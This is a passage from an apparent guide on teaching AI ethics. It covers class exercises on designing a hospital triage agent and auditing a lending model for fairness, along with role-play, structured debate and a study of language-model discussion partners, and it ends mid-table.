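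The agent's own report of uncertainty appears to be a poor trigger for handing a patient over to staff, though teams might reasonably suggest it. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were high, including the ratings for all 23 emergencies they missed. Staff can more easily check triggers such as a vital sign outside a set range, a missing measurement or a patient's request for a person.

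Choosing which answers the agent may give is a safety decision. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that a study of the consumer product ChatGPT Health found it underrated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure came from only four written cases, each in 16 variants. They ran the basic version of those four cases through six other models. With the original multiple-choice format, the models underrated 17% of emergencies. When the models answered in ordinary prose, the figure was 50%, but every answer counted as a failure advised same-day care, which the scoring classed as care within 24 to 48 hours. A team whose agent can say "see someone today" has to specify where that answer puts the patient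 in the queue.

The agent's permissions also need care. Even if the agent can only move patients up the queue, moving one patient up makes others wait longer. A cautious team might let the agent ask questions, record answers and raise an alarm, but leave the order of the queue to a nurse.

Adding a human reviewer may not correct much of the bias either. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors received information about patients above the 55th percentile of risk and considered whether to enrol them in the programme. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of risk scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked, so the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias. This step should teach students to specify what the reviewer will know that the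 agent does not, and how much time the reviewer will have.

### Where to set the threshold

In this step's invented example, 50 of 1,000 arriving patients are urgent. The team can set the agent to raise an alarm only on strong signs (design A) or on weaker signs too (design B).

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients found | 40 | 48 |
| Urgent patients missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
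| Total alarms | 135 | 333 |

B produces 8 fewer misses than A but 190 more false alarms. If a miss does *m* units of harm and a false alarm does *f*, the total harm is 10*m* + 95*f* under A and 2*m* + 285*f* under B. B is better only if 8*m* is greater than 190*f*, or when a miss is more than 23.75 times as bad as a false alarm.

Many students will probably say that a missed emergency is far worse than a false alarm. The teacher can then ask what harm false alarms do. If each one takes a nurse five minutes, 190 of them take almost 16 hours, while other patients wait. Only about one alarm in seven is real under B, compared with three in ten under A, so staff may also start to ignore alarms. The calculation is meant to show students that any threshold, even a default that nobody thought about, implies a view about how bad the two mistakes are.

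Real figures for this trade-off are scarce. Ashour and colleagues projected that AI-assisted triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 emergency visits but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. That is at most 10 additional false alarms for each miss avoided, a much better ratio than B's. But the figures come from a model with assumed thresholds, and no hospital has observed them.

Next, the teacher tells the class that 10 of the 50 urgent patients have limited English, including both of the patients B misses. B therefore finds 80% of urgent cases in that group and 100% among everyone else, a difference that its overall rate of 96% doesn't show. Comparing these rates is one of several ways to measure group fairness, which a lending case can cover more fully. Two misses are very little evidence, although if B's misses were random, both would be in this group only about 4% of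 the time.

The gap does not settle the choice between A and B. Suppose A's ten misses consist of two of the ten urgent patients with limited English and eight of the other forty, so it finds 80% of each group. A is then more equal than B, but it finds no more of the patients with limited English and misses eight more of the others. A team that prefers A because it is more equal has to justify those eight additional misses.

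Another option is to send every patient with limited English straight to a nurse and an interpreter. Suppose there are 200 such patients, and that B's false alarms are spread evenly across the groups. B already flags 65 of the 200, so the new rule sends staff another 135, of whom only two are urgent. That is 66.5 false alarms for each miss avoided. A team that chose B because it considered a miss 30 times as bad as a false alarm cannot justify the interpreter rule by the same calculation. It would need a different argument, perhaps that the hospital owes every urgent patient the same chance of being noticed. Students should learn that reducing total harm and sharing it fairly can require different designs.

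### Who answers for a mistake, and what teams hand in

For the last decision, each team takes one of the patients B missed and traces the causes. Lasater-Guttmann had students draw a causal chain from the design decisions to the bad outcome, then separate backward-looking responsibility (who is to blame for what happened) from forward-looking responsibility (who has to act to stop it happening again). The chain for a missed patient might include the target, the threshold, the lack of an interpreter and the manager who approved the launch. Several people can be responsible even though none of them caused the miss alone.

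Stanford Medicine's *Adding ethics to the mix when developing health care AI* describes developers who thought their bosses, their companies or doctors should make sure AI was used responsibly. Cho, the researcher who spoke to them, recalled remarks like "I'm just a low-level data scientist and it isn't my problem". In 2022 Cho began piloting two-hour training sessions in which developers plan an algorithm to predict diabetes risk.

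Each team hands in a two-page design covering the five decisions, its threshold calculation with a defence of the ratio it used, and the causal chain. For each important point in the chain, the team names two alternative decisions that might have prevented the miss, as Lasater-Guttmann's homework required. Each student also writes a short reflection on which decision they would now change and why, and the teacher grades it separately. Some teachers may want the class to debate the designs in assigned roles before teams hand them in. A University of San Francisco (2024) case study on racial bias in healthcare does this and includes a coding notebook for technical students.

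A teacher can also set homework on a different case, as in both Harvard modules. Lasater-Guttmann's students analysed another harmful outcome of AI, and Pope's worked on a fictional drug trial. Pope reports "overwhelmingly positive" feedback and Lasater-Guttmann calls the activity successful, but neither gives figures or mentions a comparison group. Pope also warns that the healthcare discussion ran long and left too little time for a second case on policing. The triage exercise has more steps than either module, so it probably needs two sessions.

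### What the exercise leaves out

Patients have no say in the exercise, so students guess what a frightened person with limited English would want from the agent, and nobody corrects them. Research on triage models often leaves patients out too. Nedos and colleagues, for example, state that patients and the public had no part in their study. ReelDx's *Roleplay Prompts* (2025), a company handout, includes a triage design exercise in which half the class play patients and plead their case to the system, after which students can revise their rules. The handout gives no evidence that this works, and its crisis setting makes triage about whose life is worth saving, with "social value" as one of the criteria. Classmates are also a poor substitute for real patients. A teacher could invite a patient representative or a hospital interpreter to question the designs.

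The exercise also assumes that a nurse is free whenever the agent raises an alarm or hands someone over. A threshold that works on a quiet afternoon may be unworkable at night with half the staff. Ashour and colleagues want hospitals to study the effect on workflow before they use such systems routinely, and note that remote triage can change workloads and create new training needs. A class has no ward to observe, but the teacher can give teams a budget to spend on the agent, another triage nurse or more interpreters. Teams would then have to compare the agent with other ways of helping the same patients.

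## Auditing a lending model for fairness as a class exercise

In a lending audit, students train a model that predicts who will repay a loan, then advise the lender whether to use it. The triage exercise was largely about choosing what to predict. In the lending audit, the target is easier to agree on and the mistakes are easy to count, but students can accept all the same figures and still disagree about whether the model is fair.

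This exercise combines two real classes, one at Santa Clara University that used loan records and one at Duke University that used a notebook, a document containing code, results and written notes.

### What students do in the notebook

The notebook has five steps.

1. Train a credit model. Students load past applications, with columns such as income, debts, missed payments and whether the person repaid. They hold back part of the data for testing, train a standard model on the rest, and choose the score above which the lender approves a loan. They keep each applicant's group out of the model's inputs but leave it in the file, because the audit needs it.
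2. Split the errors by group. Students count the right and wrong decisions separately for each group.
3. Choose a fairness measure, and write a paragraph defending it.
4. Try a correction, then measure everything again on the test data.
5. Write a one-page recommendation to the lender: use the model, use a corrected version, or don't use it. The page has to name who gains and who loses.

The second step gives less reliable results for small applicant groups. If the test data contains only 50 applicants from one group, an approval rate of 55% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Students should calculate this margin before they call a gap in approval rates unfair.

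### Three measures of fairness

For each group, students count four kinds of applicant:

- TP (true positives) would repay, and the model approves them.
- FN (false negatives) would repay, but the model refuses them.
- FP (false positives) would not repay, but the model approves them.
- TN (true negatives) would not repay, and the model refuses them.

Three common measures of fairness use these counts. Each requires some quantity to be the same in both groups.

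| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Approval-rate parity | (TP + FP) ÷ (TP + FN + FP + TN) |
| Equal error rates | FN ÷ (TP + FN), and also FP ÷ (FP + TN) |
| Equal predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) |

Approval-rate parity compares the share of each group that gets a loan, whether or not those people would repay. Equal error rates mean that a creditworthy applicant is equally likely to be refused in either group, and an applicant who would default is equally likely to be approved. Equal predictive value compares the share of approved applicants in each group who repay. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls these statistical parity, error rate balance and predictive parity, and students will meet both these names and others.

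Students may also encounter calibration, which requires people with the same score to be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. A calibrated score can still fail the similar-sounding test of equal predictive value, as Chouldechova explains. If most approved applicants in one group score far above the cut-off and most in the other score just above it, the first group will repay more often even though each score is equally reliable for both groups.

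### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and in group B, 500 would. In both groups, the lender's model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (TP) | 720 | 450 |
| Would repay, refused (FN) | 80 | 50 |
| Would not repay, approved (FP) | 40 | 100 |
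| Would not repay, refused (TN) | 160 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.7% | 81.8% |

The model fails two of the three tests. It passes the equal-error test because, in each group, it refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and approves 20% of those who are not creditworthy.

Both groups have reason to complain. Applicants in B are less likely to get a loan. But a third of the refused applicants in A would have repaid (80 of 240), compared with a ninth in B (50 of 450), so someone refused in A has better grounds for thinking the lender made a mistake.

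Group B's approval rate is 0.72 times group A's. Students who look for a pass mark will probably find the four-fifths rule of thumb, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. According to NT Lakis, the rule comes from US employment guidelines that four federal bodies adopted in 1978. It was only ever a reason to look more closely at a hiring procedure.

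The guidelines may not last much longer even in employment. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they reflect an unconstitutional reading of employment law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the employment regulator has since asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them. A teacher can still use 0.8 as a convenient number, but should not present it as a legal standard for lenders.

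### Why no model can pass every test

Better engineering would not fix this model. Students can derive Chouldechova's identity, which links the error rates to predictive value, in a few lines.

Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay. Write FNR for the share of creditworthy applicants the model refuses, FPR for the share of the others it approves, and PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay. As fractions of the whole group:

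TP = *p* × (1 − FNR)

FP = (1 − *p*) × FPR

Among approved applicants, the ratio of those who default to those who repay is FP ÷ TP. It is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV. Setting the two equal gives:

(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] ÷ [*p* × (1 − FNR)]

Solving for FPR gives the identity:

FPR = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first bracket depends only on the share of people in the group who would repay. It equals 4 for group A (0.8 ÷ 0.2) and 1 for group B (0.5 ÷ 0.5). If the model had the same predictive value for both groups and refused the same share of people who would repay in each, it would have to approve four times as large a share of the people who would default in A as in B. Predictive value and error rates therefore cannot both be equal across the groups unless the model never approves anyone who would default. FPR would then be zero in both groups, but no real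 lender has such a model.

Approval-rate parity conflicts with equal error rates for a similar reason. A group with repayment rate *p* has an approval rate of *p* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*) × FPR. When two groups have the same error rates, the gap between their approval rates is the difference in their repayment rates times (1 − FNR − FPR). In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if the model approves non-repayers at the same rate as repayers, which would make it useless.

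Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, and in her version *p* is the share of defendants who reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, replied that its ratings had equal predictive value for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates.

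A team therefore has to argue for a fairness measure, because it can't compute which one is correct. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Trying a correction

The simplest correction is to change only group B's cut-off. The next table gives invented results for a stricter and a looser cut-off. It also shows the effect on the lender, assuming each repaid loan earns 1 unit and each default costs 4.

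| Group B | Original | Stricter | Looser | Group A, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 450 of 500 | 360 of 500 | 490 of 500 | 720 of 800 |
| Would not repay, approved | 100 of 500 | 20 of 500 | 270 of 500 | 40 of 200 |
| Approval rate | 55% | 38% | 76% | 76% |
| Share of approved who repay | 81.8% | 94.7% | 64.5% | 94.7% |
| Correct decisions | 85% | 84% | 72% | 88% |
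| Lender's gain | 50 | 280 | −590 | 560 |
| Test the model passes | Equal error rates | Equal predictive value | Approval-rate parity | |

Each cut-off passes one test and fails the other two. When a team equalises predictive value, the ratio of B's approval rate to A's falls from 0.72 to 0.50. This stricter cut-off is also the most profitable of the three, so students should be a little suspicious of a lender that claims to have chosen equal predictive value on principle.

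Students can also adjust the training data or the training itself. Resampling changes how often each group appears. Relabelling changes some borderline past decisions before the model learns from them. Adding a penalty during training narrows the gap between groups but lowers accuracy somewhat. These methods are harder to follow than moving the cut-off because students can't see directly which applicants got a different decision, so it makes sense to start with the cut-off and have students list the applicants affected.

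Separate cut-offs are a teaching device. A team that wants to recommend them for groups defined by race or sex has a legal problem, because separate cut-offs treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group.

### Arguing for a measure

The case for approval-rate parity begins with why the groups repay at different rates. If B's applicants have lower savings because earlier lenders and employers discriminated against them, a model that predicts repayment accurately will carry that disadvantage into its lending decisions. Chouldechova thinks approval-rate parity suits hiring and university admissions but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Lending is somewhere in between, because a loan is an opportunity, like a job, but a loan that someone can't repay can leave them worse off than a refusal. The looser cut-off gives loans to 40 more creditworthy people in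 B and produces 170 more defaults in B.

One argument for equal error rates is that a person who would repay deserves the same chance of a loan as anyone else who would. This is probably the easiest of the three criteria to defend to a refused applicant. However, approved borrowers in B then default more than three times as often as those in A (18.2% against 5.3%), and a team should be ready to explain why that is acceptable.

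Under equal predictive value, approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, which protects the lender and spares some borrowers a default. But under the stricter cut-off, the lender refuses 28% of creditworthy applicants in group B, compared with 10% in group A.

Teams can apply any of these measures to applicants who are alike in some respect, such as income, an option Chouldechova notes for all of her criteria. An approval gap may vanish once students compare only people with similar incomes, but this clears the lender only if income is a fair basis for comparison, so students still have to argue about whether it is.

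Some of the disagreement over the cut-off may be misplaced, because whether a person repays depends partly on the size of the loan and the interest rate, both of which the lender controls. A team could recommend smaller or cheaper loans for borderline applicants and leave the cut-off where it is.

A real lender finds out whether its approved borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. From its records, it could calculate the 76% and 55% approval rates and the 94.7% and 81.8% repayment rates. It could not calculate that the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants, because it would not know how many of the people it refused were creditworthy. The lender therefore could not check the only test this model passes. It could estimate the missing outcomes, or approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. Invented data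 avoids this problem, so the teacher should point it out before students assume that every bank has these numbers.

### The rules on credit models

US law still forbids lenders to treat applicants differently because of race, sex, age and several other traits. It also used to allow challenges to neutral factors in a credit score because of their effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ended such challenges under the main credit discrimination law with a rule that took effect on 21 July, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Berry reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims in August. The National Urban League and another group sued over the CFPB's rule in October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*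 (2026). The law firm Cooley notes that the EU's AI Act counts credit systems as high-risk. The obligations for these systems now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

An American team that finds a ratio of 0.72 has therefore probably not found a breach of that law. This improves the exercise in one respect, because students can't leave the ethical question to the compliance department.

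### What happened in two real classes

Santa Clara tried a version of the audit in a graduate machine-learning course that Sanjiv Das taught in its business school. *How Might Data Science Students Consider Ethics?* (Vincent and Green, 2018) describes the results. About half of the more than 70 students, working in eight groups, chose one of three datasets with a likely bias problem: 11.8 million federal mortgage records, 1.3 million small-business loans, or the COMPAS data.

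The three groups that picked the small-business loans couldn't compare the model's errors across demographic groups because the data didn't include applicants' demographics, so they did ordinary prediction projects instead. That seems like a missed opportunity. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' race or sex can't run this audit either, and the groups could have made a good recommendation by explaining that they couldn't tell whether the model was fair and listing the data the lender would need to collect.

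The other five groups used Themis-ml, an open-source package for measuring and reducing bias. Its two main measures were mean difference, which for loan approvals is the gap in approval rates between groups of applicants (21 percentage points in the worked example), and consistency, which checks whether similar people get similar results.

Students found that relabelling the mortgage data could reduce racial and ethnic bias while maintaining accuracy, and they thought accuracy might improve too. This surprised one student, who had always assumed that a fairer model would be less accurate. The same student noticed that the federal records omit credit scores and said that without them the case for bias in loan approvals was "weakly supported". Vincent and Green reply that credit scores might also reflect bias.

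Federal mortgage records show what lenders decided, but not whether borrowers repaid. A model trained on those decisions is accurate when it agrees with past lenders, who may have been the source of the bias. So the students' accuracy result doesn't show whether a fairer model would also be better at predicting defaults.

Das thought the five fairness projects were among the better of the class's 25. But the groups had volunteered for them, so they may have been stronger or keener to begin with.

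Duke's module is closer to the notebook format, but it covers hiring rather than lending. Haughey, Mann and Oca describe it in *Assessing Student Learning on AI Ethics Through a Case Study* (2026). They built it around Amazon's abandoned model for screening job applications and ran it as a single session in two courses, one on machine learning and one on ethics in automation. After a short lecture, students worked in pairs to train a hiring model on an invented set of CVs from a mostly male industry. They saw that the model was biased against women and tried several corrections. Students rated their own understanding higher afterwards, though the study had no comparison group.

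Haughey and colleagues avoided Santa Clara's problem by using invented data, since whoever makes the dataset can include every column the audit needs. But the designer also decides in advance what students will find. Haughey and colleagues present the trade-off between bias and accuracy as inherent in machine learning, and one of their students concluded that "you can't eliminate bias without sacrificing accuracy", though a student at Santa Clara had learned that this isn't always true.

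Neither lesson holds in general. The loss of accuracy depends on the fairness measure, the data and what counts as a correct decision. In the worked example, requiring equal predictive value lowers accuracy in group B by one percentage point, while requiring approval-rate parity lowers it by 13. A teacher with time could give each half of the class a different dataset, then have the students compare results and see that their conclusions differ.

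### The metric-fitting objection

Critics can fairly say that this kind of exercise teaches ethics as metric-fitting, with students adjusting a model until some number looks acceptable and then stopping. Santa Clara offers some evidence of this. Raicu reports in *On Ethics and Machine Learning* that the word "ethics" came up in only one of the presentations. Even "fairness" took a while to appear, and "consistency" seemed to substitute for it. At Duke, one response to a question about future work was to "develop algorithms that force equality if needed".

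A worse model can also score better on fairness metrics. Suppose the lender in the worked example keeps its decisions for group B the same but makes those for group A much more random, approving 450 of the 800 creditworthy applicants and 100 of the other 200. In each group, it now approves 55% of applicants, and 81.8% of those approved repay. The new model passes two of the three tests, up from one, by refusing 350 creditworthy people in A instead of 80 and lending to 60 more people who will default, without making anyone in B better off.

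Vincent and Green defend the technical vocabulary because they think "ethics" is too broad a term for a machine-learning project and that measurable quantities gave students an easier starting point. Raicu is also fairly relaxed about it, concluding that students had a practical lesson in applied ethics "without, perhaps, realizing that they had". But a student who doesn't realise that a question is ethical has missed what Rest called sensitivity, and may not recognise the next one when no fairness package comes with it.

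A better reply is that, by the identity, no useful model can pass every test when repayment rates differ, so students who take the audit seriously can't settle the question with numbers alone and have to give reasons. But this depends on how the teacher sets the task. Das described the goal at Santa Clara as large gains in fairness for small losses in accuracy, which is an optimisation problem, and students solved it as one. A teacher who wants an argument has to ask for it and give marks for it. It would also help to have teams commit to a measure before they see which ones their model passes. Otherwise, a team can pick the measure that makes its model look good and justify the choice afterwards.

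The audit also starts late, after someone has decided what to predict and from which data. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning* describes a workshop at Vanderbilt University, again on Amazon's hiring tool, that covered more of the process. Small groups used a worksheet to look for bias at six stages: the objective, the choice of data, the choice of features, training and testing, the output that users see, and the performance metrics. One group sensibly decided that a hiring manager should see more than a single hire-or-reject number, an idea that would not have come from comparing error rates.

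The same worksheet would suit a lending model. At the first stage, a team could ask whether the lender wants to predict default or profit, since a borrower who pays late fees for years may be profitable. For data preparation, Janeja and Sanchez's *Rethinking Data Science Pedagogy with Embedded Ethical Considerations* has students ask whether to fill in missing values with averages from a broader population. In a loan file, the person with the missing value might be a recent immigrant with no credit history, and whoever cleans the data would decide how risky that person looks before anyone trains a model.

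## Role-play and structured debate

In the triage and lending exercises, students make decisions about patients and borrowers who are not there to object. In role-play, some students object on behalf of the people affected. A lecturer can tell a class that delivery robots might annoy cyclists, but a student who represents the cyclists at a meeting with the robot company must work out what they would ask for and how they would respond to an offer of half of it.

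Playing a role also lets students criticise each other's work with less social risk. Someone who would never criticise a classmate's design as themselves may be happy to do it when playing an angry cyclist. These are good reasons to expect role-play to teach things that a lecture can't, but none of the role-play studies described below compared role-play with lectures.

*Responsible Robotics* (Vekhter and Biswas, 2023) describes a module in two robotics courses at the University of Texas at Austin. After some reading and a written assignment, students spent three class days on MediBots, a fictional start-up that delivers medicines by semi-autonomous vehicle and drone. The teachers divided them into groups of business managers, developers, operations staff and users. On the first day, each group worked out its own part of the plan. On the second, the teachers set problems that put the groups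 at odds. In one, the developers had to replace an expensive laser sensor with cameras while the operations staff had to keep the robots running for longer.

On the third day, the class discussed effects on jobs and poorer neighbourhoods, and how an employee could object to a questionable practice. Students suggested reporting it to more senior staff, finding like-minded colleagues and pressing for an outside ombudsperson. This is practice for carrying out a decision, the last of Rest's four components.

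The exit survey drew 33 responses from the graduate course and 28 from the undergraduate one. Students agreed almost unanimously that considering the social effects of their robots was part of a roboticist's job. But Vekhter and Biswas had no comparison group and had not asked the students beforehand, so the students may already have held this view.

Three of the four groups worked for the company, and the users had to think about bystanders as well as customers. Vekhter and Biswas suggest adding a fifth group for the people who stand to benefit least.

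### Judgment Call, stage by stage

Judgment Call is a card game that Microsoft developed for its product teams, on the theory that a game makes it easier to have an awkward conversation. Players write reviews of a product from the point of view of people it affects. According to *Ethics Training Agents*, the original design has four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each, so it fits into one class with a short introduction. With the triage agent as the product, it might go like this:

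1. Identify stakeholders (10–15 minutes). Players list the agent's direct and indirect stakeholders, then add people who can't use it at all, perhaps because they are unable to speak.
2. Write reviews (10–15 minutes). Each player draws a stakeholder, a value such as privacy or inclusion, and a rating from one to five stars, then writes a review to match. A player might have to write as a night nurse who gives the agent two stars for reliability.
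3. Identify problems (10–15 minutes). The group reads the reviews and picks out the concerns that recur or seem most serious.
4. Find solutions (10–15 minutes). Players suggest changes to the design, the hospital's policies or the way staff use the agent. The original game ends with one best solution.

IoF2020's *Review Break Game Rules*, an adaptation for farming and food technology, includes some good sample reviews. In one, a small wine trader reviews a device that tracks wine shipments. The trader likes the general idea but can't afford to join, and complains that nobody has decided who will deal with the extra problems the tracking reveals. In this version, one player shuffles the reviews before the group reads them aloud. This probably makes a review easier to criticise, since its writer is less likely to be the one reading it.

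If students chose the ratings themselves, many would probably have a patient with limited English give the agent one star and describe a bad experience. A student who draws a five-star rating card has to work out why that patient might like the agent, perhaps because it speaks their language at three in the morning, when the hospital's interpreter isn't there. Random ratings won't produce an accurate portrait, but they make it harder for students to write the same helpless victim every time.

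The review is still a student's guess. Microsoft's *Responsible innovation* acknowledges that the game does not replace user research, and that what people can imagine depends on their own experience. It also recommends a "community jury", in which affected people question the product team directly, and suggests allowing at least an hour and a half to three hours for it. Few classes could arrange one, but a patient representative or interpreter who comes to question the triage designs could also point out which reviews seem unrealistic.

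### Loud voices and quiet ones

Open discussion favours people who like talking. In Texas, the instructors sat in with the groups and coaxed quiet students into taking part. The instructors found this extremely helpful, but what is manageable with four groups is not manageable with forty.

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, try the different solution of omitting discussion from most of the session. They ran three pilots in 2024, one of them with 15 students on a Trustworthy AI course at a German university. The students considered a chatbot that would give them study advice, career advice and emotional support. Each wrote some thoughts and a recommendation in a deliberately small space. They then sat in a circle and took turns reading aloud what they had written, without explanation or comment, while everyone else copied it down.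 Finally, each student chose someone else's recommendation and read it aloud.

Students liked that everyone was guaranteed a turn to contribute. But shy students read too fast or too quietly, and the moderators had to ask them to repeat themselves. This happened more often with students who weren't native English speakers.

The procedure did not keep students from converging either. One student said they would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy. The full exercise ends with small groups rereading their notes for isolated ideas worth keeping, but the 90-minute student version left this step out. Teachers who are short of time would probably do better to cut something else.

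In a similar exercise about an AI tutor, 20 researchers and professionals at a workshop played stakeholders, and Crafa and Scantamburlo noticed many stock phrases such as "human in the loop". The German students, speaking as students, often wrote in the first person about their own hopes and worries. The groups differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove much, but it suggests starting with a system that affects the class itself, so that students can speak for themselves before playing people unlike them. Neither pilot measured participants before and after, so the evidence consists of worksheets, feedback and moderators' observations.

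### Arguing both sides

Debate gives students a strong incentive to find evidence, but an equally strong incentive to ignore evidence that helps the other team. Structured academic controversy, also called constructive controversy, is meant to keep the first incentive and remove the second. *Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) explains the procedure. The teacher puts students into groups of four, splits each group into two pairs and assigns the pairs opposite sides. Later the pairs swap sides. At the end, the group stops arguing for either side and writes a joint report instead of choosing a winner. Each student also takes a test on both positions.

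*Applying constructive controversy* (Vollmer, Gockel and Manser, 2025) gives timings for an 85-minute version. The right-hand column applies it to the earlier choice between two settings for the triage agent. Design B missed 8 fewer urgent patients than design A but raised 190 more false alarms.

| Step | Time | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the assigned side | 20 min | One pair builds the best case for A, the other for B |
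| Present and challenge | 20 min | Each pair presents, then answers the other's objections |
| Swap sides and prepare | 10 min | The pair that defended A now prepares the case for B, and vice versa |
| Present and challenge again | 20 min | Each pair argues for the design it has just attacked |
| Agree on a joint position | 10 min | The four look for an answer they can all defend |
| Reflect | 5 min | They discuss how the group worked |

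Vollmer and colleagues added the second round of challenges and had students change places before they swapped sides. The joint position is meant to be a new proposal, not a vote for A or B. A group might recommend B when the department is fully staffed and A at night, or B with a quick second check before an alarm reaches a nurse. Ten minutes is a short time to develop one, and a tired group may settle for a midpoint between A and B. Requiring the joint position to answer one reason from each side would help.

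Johnson and colleagues combined the available studies of the format in a meta-analysis. The table gives the average advantage of structured controversy as an effect size in standard deviations, with the number of studies in brackets. "Quick agreement" means that students avoided disagreement and compromised early.

| Outcome | Against debate | Against quick agreement | Against working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
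| Achievement and quality of decisions | 0.40 (6) | 0.68 (15) | 0.87 (19) |
| Reasoning | 1.35 (1) | 0.62 (2) | 0.90 (15) |
| Understanding the other perspective | 0.22 (2) | 0.91 (9) | 0.86 (1) |
| Motivation | 0.45 (5) | 0.75 (12) | 0.71 (4) |
| Liking one another | 0.72 (6) | 0.24 (8) | 0.81 (3) |

This is fairly good evidence that structured disagreement beats working alone or agreeing quickly. The evidence that it beats ordinary debate is much weaker. Swapping sides should help most with understanding the other perspective, but its advantage over debate on that measure was small and came from two studies. The large advantage in reasoning came from one. Johnson and colleagues also promote the method and did much of the research, and the results are about learning in general rather than ethics. Vollmer and colleagues, though, cite a 2010 study by Tichy and colleagues that found benefits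 for moral development.

Vollmer and colleagues' own study involved 116 students in 29 teams, who debated whether an organisation should trust its employees to manage their working hours or make them clock in. Students in teams that rated the discussion as more constructive also reported learning more, which the researchers interpret as a positive effect of the method. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because every team used the method and the students gave both ratings in the same questionnaire afterwards. Students who enjoyed the session may simply have rated everything about it highly.

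The link between the two ratings was stronger among students who usually avoid conflict. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone has to argue, so these students cannot withdraw. If this is right, assigning sides may help quiet students more than inviting them to speak up.

### Grading a debate

Grading can easily undo the benefits of structured debate. Johnson and colleagues report that in competitive settings, controversy tends to make students reject both their opponents' ideas and the opponents themselves. *Ethics game design* (2019) outlines a contest of roughly this kind, in which four teams take turns judging the other three and everyone finishes by naming the best and worst team in a secret ballot. Its rule that every member must speak in every scenario is worth borrowing, but the ballot seems like a bad idea for a class that is supposed to be learning to listen.

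A simple alternative gives each student up to three points on each of three criteria, for a total of nine.

| Criterion | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of evidence | Makes claims with little support | Supports the main claims with relevant facts | Also says what the evidence can't settle |
| Fair statement of the other side | Leaves out its main argument | States the argument accurately | States it so well that the other pair would accept it as their own |
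| Revision of one's view | Repeats the opening position | Says what changed, or that nothing did | Names the argument responsible and explains why it did or didn't succeed |

In the triage debate, a student could earn full marks for evidence by citing the 190 extra false alarms and noting that the harm each one does depends on how busy the nurses are. For the second criterion, the teacher can ask the other pair whether they recognise their own case. They have little reason to be harsh as long as the pairs aren't competing for marks.

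Revision is the hardest to grade fairly. If a teacher gives points for changing one's mind, students will pretend to change theirs. The scheme therefore gives points for the explanation, and a student whose view hasn't changed can earn all three by addressing the best objection. A teacher still can't tell whether the explanation is sincere. The scheme gives no marks for delivery, because confident speakers already have enough advantages.

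A teacher with 25 groups can't listen to all of them, so each student should hand in a short note covering the three criteria. The teacher can give each group a separate mark for its joint report. This scheme is untested, and two teachers should try it on the same few notes before relying on it.

### Debating with language models

*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce the work of running these sessions. The researchers, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, built an online version of Judgment Call and tried it with 45 science and engineering undergraduates in groups of three. Three language-model participants joined each group, and another model moderated. All the models ran on GPT-4o, which was well behind the best models by the time the study appeared.

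The students played engineers designing a smart lens with a tiny camera that records memories, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. They knew which participants were models. One model played a social-welfare student who worried about people being left out, another played a philosophy student who stressed duties and worst cases, and a third played an engineering student who wanted practical solutions. These are rather stock characters, and the only woman has the caring role, so using models does not get rid of stereotypes.

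Students rated themselves on eight statements about ethical sensitivity just before and just after the session. Four were about awareness, such as recognizing that design choices can affect stakeholders differently, and four were about reasoning through consequences, such as being able to identify ethical problems in technology projects. Both scores rose sharply, with effect sizes of 1.43 for awareness and 1.28 for reasoning.

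Those are very large effects for about an hour of discussion, and I would not take them at face value. The students reported that they were aware of stakeholders and could identify problems just after spending the hour listing both. A statement beginning "I can identify" is also closer to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability, than to sensitivity. Nobody tested what the students would notice in a new case.

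The study had no comparison group. The researchers explain that three students without models would make a smaller group, while six students would change several things at once. Both points are true, but either comparison would still have been useful, because a teacher deciding whether to adopt the system mostly wants to know if it works better than giving the same students a pack of cards.

Students also rated one another and the models on a four-point scale.

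| Average rating | Fellow students | Welfare model | Philosophy model | Engineering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
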